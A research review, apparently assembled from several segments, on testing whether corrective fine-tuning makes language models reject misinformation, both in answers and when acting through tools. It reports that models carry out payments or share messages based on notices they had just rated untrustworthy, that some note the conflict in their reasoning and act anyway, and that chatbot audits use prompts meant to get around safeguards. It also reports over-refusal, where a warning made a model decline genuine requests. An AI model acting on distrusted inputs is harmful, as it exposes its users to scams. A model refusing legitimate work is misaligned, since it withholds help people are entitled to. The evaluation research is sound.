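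Even this limited transfer seems difficult. *Detecting Fallacies in Climate Misinformation* (2024) concludes that earlier systems, including Jin's, had low accuracy. Later attempts to use argument structure have brought modest gains. *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree* (2024), which maps how words such as "therefore" connect the parts of an argument, reports F1 improvements of up to 3.45% for detecting fallacies and 6.75% for naming them.

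The two collections also contain only fallacious examples, so *CoCoLoFa* (2024) could report only recall on them (the share of fallacies that a system finds). *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* added valid sentences from SNLI, a collection based on photo captions, but a classifier can distinguish captions from arguments about climate policy without assessing their logic. Sound arguments about the climate would be a better control.

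Omar's results show that models can recognise a fallacy and still accept the false claim it supports. According to Science-Based Medicine, every model recognised explicit fallacies in prompts more than 80% of the time. The models also found fallacies in up to 62% of the neutral prompts. Yet endorsement by a senior clinician, a textbook appeal to authority, did not lower acceptance of the false claims. Recognising the fallacy evidently didn't lead the models to doubt the claim, and logically it didn't have to, since a senior clinician can also endorse true advice.

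There is less evidence on fabricated citations than on the other four forms, because none of these training studies tests them. The clinician's endorsement is the closest substitute, but it cites no study that a model could recognise as invented.

None of these studies trains a model to reject claims in one form and then compares trained and untrained forms on the same held-out claims. Guo, Xu and Ritter's collection has most of the material for this experiment. A developer could train a model on half of the 216 falsehoods as direct questions, along with their true counterparts, and test it on the other half in all five forms. The true test claims would also need to appear in every form, including the personal stories and the supporting context. Training a second model only on presuppositions would show whether transfer works equally well in both directions.

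## False claims about events after training

In the tests described so far, a model could in principle judge each claim from facts it learned in training. It can't do this for claims about events that happened after training. It can only judge such a claim by its plausibility, source and wording, look it up if it has a search tool, or say that it doesn't know.

### The right answer when the model cannot know

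Take two invented notices:

- "On Tuesday the water company told homes in Eastfield to boil their tap water until Friday."
- "On Tuesday the water company told homes in Westfield to boil their tap water until Friday."

Suppose a model is shown two notices about events after its training, a real warning for people in Eastfield and a false notice that is just as plausible. Nothing in the wording shows which is true. Over many such pairs, a model without search will reject true and false notices about equally often, so its d′, which measures how well it tells them apart, will be close to zero however it was trained. If corrective fine-tuning raises its rejection rate from 20% to 90%, a test that uses only false notices will show a gain of 70 percentage points. But the model will also reject about 90% of true notices, and so will tell people in Eastfield to ignore a real warning.

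The scoring should therefore give the model a reason to admit that it can't tell. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and "I can't tell" earns 0. If a share q of the notices is false, rejecting a notice earns on average

q − k(1 − q),

which is positive only if q is greater than k/(1 + k). When k is 3, rejecting everything pays only if more than 75% of the notices are false. In a test with no true notices, q is 1 and rejecting everything always pays.

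Which answer is correct depends on the claim and on whether the model can search.

| Claim | Correct answer without search | Correct answer with search |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible report of a recent event | Says it can't tell and suggests where to check | Gives the verdict that reliable sources support |
| An old falsehood attached to a recent event, such as last week's microchip hearing | Rejects the microchips and leaves the hearing open | Rejects the microchips and reports what was said at the hearing |
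| A recent event that contradicts known facts, such as a marathon run in 40 minutes | Rejects it and explains why | Rejects it and looks for the source of the error |
| A claim that no reliable source has covered | Says it can't tell | Says that it found no reliable confirmation |

The last row matters because a search about a new false story may return little besides the articles that contain it. Lawfare describes a story in Russian state media about a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen, supposedly killed in a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. The attack was real, but the pilot did not exist.

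Detecting a false premise in a question is also a separate skill from finding the right answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on questions drawn from the same day's BBC reports. The chatbot that was best at detecting false premises caught 80% of them but came second in accuracy on the adversarial questions. The most accurate chatbot caught 59% but made up for it with better search. Testers should therefore score the two skills separately, since corrective fine-tuning is more likely to affect the detection of false premises.

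### Splitting by date

To test a model on new events, the tester needs three dates: when the base model's training data ends, when the corrective data ends, and when each test claim first appeared. In the following example, the base model's data ends in December 2025 and the corrective data in March 2026.

| First appearance of the claim | Could the base model know about it? | Could the corrective data cover it? | What the claim tests |
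|---|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2025 | Yes | Yes | New claims about familiar events |
| January to March 2026 | No | Yes | Whether the corrections taught the model recent facts |
| From April 2026 | No | No | New events |

The base model's cutoff can be hard to establish. *Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of people using a chatbot to spread or resist disinformation, notes that official cutoffs often differ drastically from effective ones. The official cutoff may be too late, because a model can know little about the last months before it. The model in that study had been fine-tuned largely on text from GPT-4, which had an older cutoff, so its effective cutoff could have been anywhere between September 2021 and January 2024. A test on new events should use the latest plausible date. For an open-weight model, the day the developer released the weights is a safe limit, because the training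 data can't be newer.

The corrective data is as recent as its newest item, including corrections and truthful examples. A fact-check from March may mention events from that month even if the myth it refutes is ten years old.

For each test claim, the tester should look for the earliest post or article that makes it. The date of the fact-check is no substitute, since the claim may have circulated for months before anyone checked it. The dates of web pages are often uncertain too. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* found a trustworthy publication date for only 40% of 5,565 pieces of evidence in AVeriTeC. Another 40% had only the date a web archive saved the page, which may be later than the publication date.

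An old narrative retold about a new event stays in its old claim family. For example, the correction to the earlier ballot-paper myth already refutes most of the claim "Officials hid tracking chips in the ballot papers for last Sunday's election", so a model that rejects it may just have recognised the myth. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a claim that belongs in a new family. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets claimed that Ukraine had done it. Blaming the victim is an old tactic, but no correction about an earlier attack shows who shelled this building.

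The verdict also needs a date. In April 2020, Facebook was removing posts that said COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. It allowed them again in May 2021, when the idea was getting serious attention. The tester should record what was known on the day of the test and leave out claims whose status is still changing.

If the model can search, the tester also has to control what it finds. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* gave the model Qwen3-14B different evidence about the same 2,513 claims. The model judged 75.3% correctly without evidence, 78.2% with evidence published by the date of the claim and 84.4% with all the evidence. At least half of this last increase comes from claims for which the researchers could find no early evidence. For claims with early evidence, later evidence added 3.1 points. According to earlier work that the paper cites, date filters in live search engines are unreliable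 because they still return newer pages. It is safer to save the search results on a fixed day and give every model the same copy.

### Before and after the cutoff

Guo, Xu and Ritter tested models with queries that take false claims for granted. They compared claims that first appeared before 2024 with claims from 2025, most of which were too recent to be in the models' training data. The models reinforced the recent falsehoods far more often. Most models got the lowest score on more than 70% of the 2025 queries, and few replies questioned the claim or suggested checking it.

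The comparison has several weaknesses. The chatbot conversations in the collection were published before 2025, so all the 2025 claims must come from social media. The models did best on queries from chatbot conversations, perhaps because many of those claims are famous, so part of the gap may reflect the source rather than the date. The 2025 group is also probably small, since the researchers collected only 58 social-media claims from almost ten years of fact-checks. Their scale gives 3 points out of 5 to a reply that suggests checking the claim, although that is often the best answer a model without search can give.

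*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* reports the opposite error. The researchers asked Qwen3-14B whether claims from AVeriTeC were true, then asked again with names, places and dates replaced by placeholders. This roughly imitates an unfamiliar event, because the model can no longer recall what happened.

| Qwen3-14B | Original claims | Masked claims |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 42.1% | 13.1% |
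| False claims rejected | 84.6% | 93.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% |

For example, the model went from certain acceptance to certain rejection of the true claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020. GPT-2 XL, whose training data ends in 2017, accepted more of the true claims after masking, so losing information doesn't always make a model more likely to answer "false".

The two results are compatible. Guo, Xu and Ritter used queries that asked for help or advice, and models tended to accept the premise. Qwen3-14B, however, had to answer "true" or "false" and tended to answer "false". In both cases, the form of the question may have influenced the answer more when the model had no relevant facts. Corrective fine-tuning could easily strengthen the tendency to answer "false", so a test on new events needs to include recent true claims in every question form.

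Classifiers trained to detect misinformation can also become less accurate as the news changes. Schlicht (2025), in *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation*, examined PolitiFact statements from 2010 to 2024. The early statements came mostly from politicians and were fairly balanced between true and false, while the recent ones came mainly from social media, contained much more misinformation, and had a more negative tone. A detector that had learned the style of the early falsehoods would have found fewer familiar cues in the later ones. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* also cites a study that traced detectors' errors to names that were associated with one label in the past but not in later events. These findings explain why detectors can become less accurate, but they don't show how quickly a corrected language model would.

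### Audits of chatbots on current falsehoods

NewsGuard, which tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, regularly tests major chatbots on ten false claims from the news. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) describes three types of prompt. Neutral prompts ask about the claim, leading prompts assume that it is true, and malicious prompts try to get around the chatbot's safeguards. An audit of 11 chatbots therefore produces 330 replies.

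NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of replies in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for January 2026. NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots again in May 2026 and provides the results on request.

We can learn little about training from these changes. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that between the 2024 and 2025 audits, developers gave the chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. Suppose a chatbot used to decline 30 of 100 questions and now answers those 30, half of them wrongly. It repeats 15 more falsehoods but also debunks 15 more. NewsGuard's broader "fail rate" also counts refusals as failures, which penalises a model for declining to answer when it lacks the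 information.

The claims also change from one audit to the next. In NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the fail rate fell from 40% in June to 25% in July, which is more likely to reflect easier claims or changes to the products than a sudden improvement in judgement. For a fail rate of 28%, the 95% interval is somewhere between about ±5 and ±28 points. The narrower interval would apply if all 330 replies were independent, and the wider one if every chatbot reacted to a given claim in the same way, since the ten claims would then be the only independent evidence.

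NPR and NewsGuard ran a separate test in July 2026 with 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025. They asked six chatbots with web access one neutral and one leading question about each narrative. A reply counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. On average the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time, and all six corrected the premise of "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Google objected that many of the "failed" replies gave useful context and links. The result can't be compared directly with the 28%, because this test had no malicious prompts and counted muddled replies as failures.

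These audits test no true claims, and they measure whole products, in which search can matter as much as the model. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the replies where Anthropic's Claude failed than where it succeeded. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it published fact-checks of the claims, so an online fact-check does not guarantee a correct reply. To isolate the effect of corrective fine-tuning, a tester would have to run the same model with and without it, using the same saved search results.

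### Booster training

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* proposes "booster" updates, in which developers train the model on new falsehoods as they emerge. Raza and colleagues also call for tests of whether immunisation against established misinformation helps with newer claims, but none of their three main experiments splits the claims by date. The paper does not establish how often a model needs a booster or whether a short update works as well as full retraining.

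The closest evidence comes from fact-checks that models may have read in ordinary training. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected 93% of those that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked and 76% of the others. They also tended to use the vocabulary of published corrections that had appeared in time for training. Corrections in the training data therefore plausibly help with the claims they address. However, fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which may have been easier to reject anyway, and the study didn't train any models. It also doesn't show that a correction helps models reject later fabrications, as a booster would need to do to protect a model between updates.

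An experiment would start with a model that has already had corrective fine-tuning and give one copy a booster of recent falsehoods with corrections. It would compare this copy with four others:

| Other copy | Further training | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No update | None | The total effect of the booster |
| Old corrections | The same amount, on older falsehoods | Whether the falsehoods need to be recent |
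| Recent facts | True reports on the same events, without the falsehoods | Whether up-to-date knowledge is enough |
| Full retraining | The base model trained again on all the corrections, old and new | Whether a short update is as good |

All five copies would then answer matched true and false claims from before the booster, from the period it covers and from the months after it. The older claims would show whether the update made the model forget earlier corrections. Claims from the period the booster covers should come from families absent from the training data. Claims from the following months would show whether any benefit extends to new events and how quickly it fades, which would indicate how often to repeat the booster. The experiment should also cover several periods, because one month's news may be unusually easy.

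No published study appears to have made this comparison for language models. *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (2026) uses a similar design to test detectors. It takes false claims by the former Brazilian president Jair Bolsonaro, sorts them by month, and tests how well models detect later ones. Its two schedules, "Walk Forward" and "Expand", probably use a moving and a growing window of training data, judging by their names. Of the two models, PTT5 got similar results with both schedules, while BERTimbau's results varied more. Whether a developer needs to keep the old corrections in each update may therefore also depend on the model.

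Boosters carry a particular risk because the base model can't judge the claims in them. In Wei and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, training one model on claims it couldn't judge made it behave erratically. A booster made up only of recent falsehoods could teach a model that recent news is false. Negation neglect may also be more likely, since pretraining data contains few or no rebuttals of a new myth. A booster should therefore also include recent true claims, with replies that confirm them, and some claims that nobody can yet verify, with replies that say so.

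## From rejecting a claim to refusing to act on it

Most of the tests so far have scored what a model writes about a claim. Models increasingly work as agents, which can also call tools (functions that send a message, pay a bill or fill in a web form). Suppose a user pastes in the false notice about boiling water in Westfield and writes, "Please send this to everyone on my street." The user hasn't asked whether the notice is true, and a model that would call it doubtful if asked may still send it.

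A model's refusals in conversation poorly predict what it does with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) tested five models on matching harmful requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10 to 52% of the requests it refused in conversation led to an unsafe tool call. Those requests were recognisably harmful, whereas forwarding a notice is harmful only if the notice is false, so the model has even less reason to stop.

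### Acting on notices that the model distrusts

Kanaan and colleagues tested this with 196 false notices, each paired with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 asked for payments or credentials, such as a one-time bank code, and 117 concerned logistics, such as a changed date or location. The model first rated how credible the notice was, from 1 to 7. The user then asked for an action based on the notice, and the model could use simulated tools to submit a form, send a payment, share a message or add a calendar event. A tool call counted as harmful if it was complete and contained the details that would cause the loss.

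| Model | Harmful calls, no rating question | Harmful calls, rating first | Harmful calls on notices rated 3 or lower | Genuine requests carried out, rating first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 99% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 89% |

The models acted on 27 to 99% of the false notices that they had just rated as untrustworthy. Four of the five models were still more likely to act on notices they had rated as more trustworthy. But a low rating made little difference for Llama, which acted on 63% of the false notices it had rated as untrustworthy and 75% of all false notices.

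The kind of notice mattered more. Gemini made no harmful calls in response to requests for credentials or payments. But it acted on 48% of the logistics notices, even though it had rated them only 1.70 on average. The four open-weight models acted on 93 to 99% of the logistics notices. A general tendency to withhold credentials and payment details may explain the refusals, as it may have in the group's earlier experiment.

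Acting on a logistics notice isn't always a reasoning mistake, because a model often can't tell a true notice from a false one, as with the boil-water notices. Acting on a notice just after rating it near the bottom of the scale is harder to defend. The scoring may still be too harsh in these cases, because it treats a call with a warning to the user the same as one without.

The user's explicit request explains much of the behaviour. In another condition, the user forwarded the notice with the necessary details and asked the model to handle it as it thought best. Harmful calls fell to 54% of their previous level, and on distrusted notices they fell from 67% to 27%. Genuine actions fell by a similar proportion, so the models had become less active without becoming more selective.

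Making the notices look more like scams had much less effect. When Kanaan and colleagues added spelling errors, urgent wording and capital letters, the average credibility rating fell by 0.96 points, but the rate of harmful calls fell by only 4.8 percentage points. A defence that lowers a model's credibility ratings may therefore do little to change its actions.

Newer models show the same gap on websites. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites and had six current models carry out ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. Each site showed a sign of the fraud before the final step. The models completed the fraudulent transaction in 11 to 35% of cases, yet when asked directly whether a site was legitimate, they recognised 88 to 100% of the scams. They mistook at most 9% of the legitimate sites for scams, so general suspicion can't explain their high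 recognition rates.

### The rating question as a protection

Users rarely ask a model to rate a message before acting on it. When Kanaan and colleagues left out the rating question, harmful calls rose by 15 percentage points on average across the five models. They rose by 27 points for credentials and payments and by 7 for logistics, where most models already acted on nearly everything.

The rating question therefore makes the test understate how often the model acts on false notices. Gemma-2-27B appears to act on 72% of them when the test includes the rating question, but it would act on 97% for a user who simply makes the request. A tester needs both conditions, and the one without the rating is closer to ordinary use.

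The question may help by making the model form a judgement it would otherwise skip. *SEAM* (2026) studied agents that had to combine facts from different screens, such as a patient's pacemaker and a booking for an MRI scan. In 98.8% of the runs that ended in harm without a reasoning step, the agents never mentioned the relevant fact about the person. When asked about the same pages, models flagged most of the harms they went on to cause.

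However, a model can make the right judgement and still act against it. With reasoning switched on, one DeepSeek model wrote down the conflict in 81 to 87% of its harmful runs and confirmed the action anyway. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) likewise found that information about safety was still readable in models' internal states when they chose an action. The link from judgement to action seems to be weak, and training that improves only the judgement wouldn't strengthen it.

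### Warnings and prebunks judged by actions

Kanaan and colleagues also tested whether a message in the prompt could reduce harmful calls. In a 44-word forewarning, they told the model that messages about urgent deadlines, account verification or fees are often fraudulent, and that it should check them through an official channel. Two longer prebunks added a generated example and a refutation. The example was written as a news report in one prebunk and as an instruction, like the test notices, in the other.

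Compared with an unrelated message, the forewarning cut harmful calls by 8 to 21 percentage points in four of the five models. Qwen3-14B hardly changed, although its credibility ratings separated false notices from genuine ones better. Neither prebunk did better than the forewarning on any model. In the group's earlier study of 20 notices, the benefit of a worked example depended on the model. Gemma-2-27B acted on 23% of false notices with the example and 44% with the warning alone, but Llama-3.1-8B did worse with the example, acting on 32% compared with 20% with the warning alone.

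The forewarning cut Gemini's harmful calls from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of genuine requests that Gemini carried out from 89% to 48%. The difference between the two rates shrank from 60 to 41 points, so the forewarning made Gemini more cautious but not more selective. On Gemma-2-27B the difference grew from 27 to 40 points, because the model still carried out 92% of genuine requests.

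Reminding the models of their own ratings just before they acted lowered the rate of harmful calls by 16 percentage points on average, about as much as the forewarning did. On Gemma-2-9B the reminder worked much better than the forewarning, with harmful calls at 56% after the reminder and 79% after the forewarning. This model's ratings were apparently useful but did not guide its actions without the reminder.

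### Fine-tuning models to decline false notices

Since prompts gave only partial protection, Kanaan and colleagues used a form of corrective fine-tuning to teach Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B not to act on false notices.

The training set contains 249 generated false notices and 249 genuine counterparts, all separate from the 196 pairs above. In each example, the user shows the model a notice, lists the four available actions, says the model may also take no action, and makes a request. The model learns to carry out the request if the notice is genuine, and otherwise to take no action and reply with a fixed sentence saying that the message shows signs of being false or a scam and asking the user to verify it. Only the reply counts towards the loss, and no example contains a rating question.

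The researchers trained the control copy on 498 genuine items with the same settings. They trained the defended model and the control three times each, varying the random start and the order of the data.

They then tested all the copies on 204 real attacks that were not in the training data and 203 genuine requests. Of the attacks, 104 came from fact-checkers' archives and 100 were smishing messages, which are scams sent by text message. One of these says that a parcel has been returned and asks the recipient to reschedule delivery through a link.

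| Model and condition | Harmful calls: untrained | Harmful calls: control | Harmful calls: defended | Genuine requests carried out: untrained | Genuine requests carried out: control | Genuine requests carried out: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
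| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

With the rating question, the defended models acted on far fewer real attacks. This had little effect on how many genuine requests Llama carried out, but Gemma failed to carry out about one in six.

Much of the protection disappeared without the rating question. Leaving it out raised harmful calls by 44 points on the defended Llama model and 28 on the defended Gemma model, compared with 15 and 7 on the untrained versions. The untrained models had less room to get worse, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. One possibility is that a low rating earlier in the conversation makes the trained refusal more likely to follow. The models can't have learned this from examples, because the training included no requests for a rating.

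The most encouraging result came from Gemma when the test did not require a rating. The defended model declined or failed to complete more than half of the attacks but still carried out 99.0% of the genuine requests, so it had not just learned to refuse. Its performance on genuine requests dropped almost only when the test required a rating.

The corresponding Llama result is the unstable one mentioned earlier. The average reduction against the control was 27 points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 62 points to an increase of 8. If the researchers calculated this interval in the usual way, the difference from the control had a standard deviation of about 14 points across runs. A developer who trained this model once could therefore get much more or much less protection than the average. The published intervals for the rating-first results extend only about 4 points either way,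 but they don't include this variation between runs.

Adding a prebunk to the defended models lowered harmful calls further, to 12.9% on Llama and 7.4% on Gemma. But the share of genuine requests they carried out also fell, to 76.0% and 71.6%, and Kanaan and colleagues advise against the combination.

### How the control changes the measured effect

With the rating question, the defended Llama model made harmful calls 70 points less often than the control, but only 50 points less often than the untrained model. For Gemma, the reductions were 83 and 71 points. The effect looks larger against the control because the control was trained only on examples that end in an action, which made it more willing to act.

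*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found this side effect. Fine-tuning on harmless web and coding tasks made models more likely to carry out harmful ones.

A developer deciding whether to release the defended model needs to know how much safer it is than the current one, and for Llama that difference is 50 points. The 70-point figure estimates how much the false notices and refusals contribute to a training set that would otherwise teach the model always to act. This estimate combines the effects of two lessons, that the model should sometimes take no action and that it should do so when a notice is false.

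Another control could separate them by training a copy of the model with 249 requests that it should decline for an unrelated reason, such as a payment with no amount or a message with no recipient. If this copy also declined many real attacks, part of the benefit would come from practice at not acting. If it acted on them as often as the untrained model does, more of the benefit would come from the false notices.

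### How far the learned refusal transferred

The defended models had trained on notices written by language models, yet they declined attacks written by real scammers and claims that had circulated online. This is evidence of transfer to new sources and wording. Kanaan and colleagues did not report how the defended models did on new generated notices like those in training, so there is no baseline for calculating how much transferred.

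The test used the same four tools and response format as the training. The topics probably overlapped too, since 192 of the 249 false notices were about consumer finance, technology, disasters or health scams, and smishing often involves accounts and payments. The results therefore don't show whether a model would decline to delete a file or cancel an appointment on the basis of a false notice.

The false notices may also differ from the genuine ones in ways other than truth. In the one training pair the researchers print in full, the false notice says that a university is closing and that students must reapply for financial aid by 5 PM that day or lose it. The genuine notice says registration for a volunteer fair is open. A model could learn to decline messages with deadlines and threats, whether or not they are true. The same rule would work on many scam messages, which also use deadlines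 and threats.

The genuine test requests don't rule this out, because the researchers built them by the same procedure as the genuine counterparts to the original 196 notices, and many may be similarly calm. A model that acted on calm messages and declined alarming ones could do well on both halves of the test. The fixed refusal doesn't help either, because it contains no reason specific to the notice. In the drug-name study, by contrast, graders could check whether the model had identified the flaw in the request.

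Learning to be careful with urgent demands may still be useful for a tool that handles payments. But urgency is a style cue, and a tester could detect reliance on it by varying urgency and truth independently, as described earlier.

A tester could put a school's official calendar in the conversation, so that the model has something to check against, and then add one of two equally calm notices. One notice agrees with the calendar, and the other gives the wrong date for an exam. If the model adds only the correct exam date to the user's diary, it has relied on the evidence rather than the tone of the notice.

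### When the answer changes but the decision does not

An action can also depend on a fact missing from the request. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested how training on false statements affects such actions. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered fact. They trained control models on true statements in the same positions.

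The direct test compared the probabilities that a model gave to the true and false capitals as endings to a sentence. After the false training, the model gave the false capital the higher probability in 95.8 to 100% of cases.

The researchers then used the models' answers in a guessing game that was not part of the training. Eight cards each showed a city, and the model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picked the card that best fit the answers. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for models trained on falsehoods than for the controls.

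Some of this contrast comes from the game's design. The rule can correct one wrong answer, and the false capital wins only if several of the model's answers favour it. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false one on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27 to 29% for truthfully trained versions. That shift is larger than in the game but still far from the direct test's 100%. For the two smallest models, the training data also contained 465 true statements about each altered capital, which may have kept the true fact available.

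The direct test can miss damage as well as exaggerate it. With 500 false statements per fact, the smallest model still preferred the true capital on the direct test in 15 of 33 cases. Yet in the game, those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one. Training on false statements also lowered game accuracy by 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because mixed answers led to a third city.

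These experiments trained models on falsehoods, not to reject them, so they don't measure corrective fine-tuning. A follow-up comes closer by training one small model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) on the true statements after the false ones. In the version where the false statements had replaced the true ones, this correction restored the right answers on 96.4–100% of direct questions. But accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing, while models that received the same correction after truthful training scored 88.4%.

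The model had not gone back to the false capitals, which it chose on only 25 of 825 boards in the game. It had almost stopped distinguishing questions that called for "true" from those that called for "false". The follow-up is therefore evidence that correction can damage a model's ability to use a fact, not that the falsehood survived correction. This evidence is narrow, because it comes from three runs of one model and game accuracy after correction was 82.7% when the false statements had been added alongside the true ones.

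Tian and Rizoiu also trained a small model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually charged 24 people over fires allegedly lit on purpose and taken some form of legal action against 183. After training on the posts, the model wrote about arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, but only seven of those gave the figure of 183. Searching for that number would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

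Corrected versions of the posts reduced the arrest claims to 3 of 36 answers, but the model still gave a wrong count of the people charged in 18 of 36, compared with 17 after the false posts. A correction can therefore remove the misleading story and still leave the model with a wrong figure that affects later decisions.

For corrective fine-tuning, a tester could add decisions that depend on the corrected fact without stating the myth. For the microchip myth, the user might ask for help with a hospital's MRI safety form: "It asks about implanted electronic devices. I've never had an operation, only a Covid jab. What should I tick?" The model should answer "no". The tester should give this form, and others unrelated to vaccines, to the corrected model, the untrained model and a copy trained on unrelated true statements. If the corrected model makes mistakes on all the forms, the training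 has damaged its ability to fill them in, even if it now rejects the myth.
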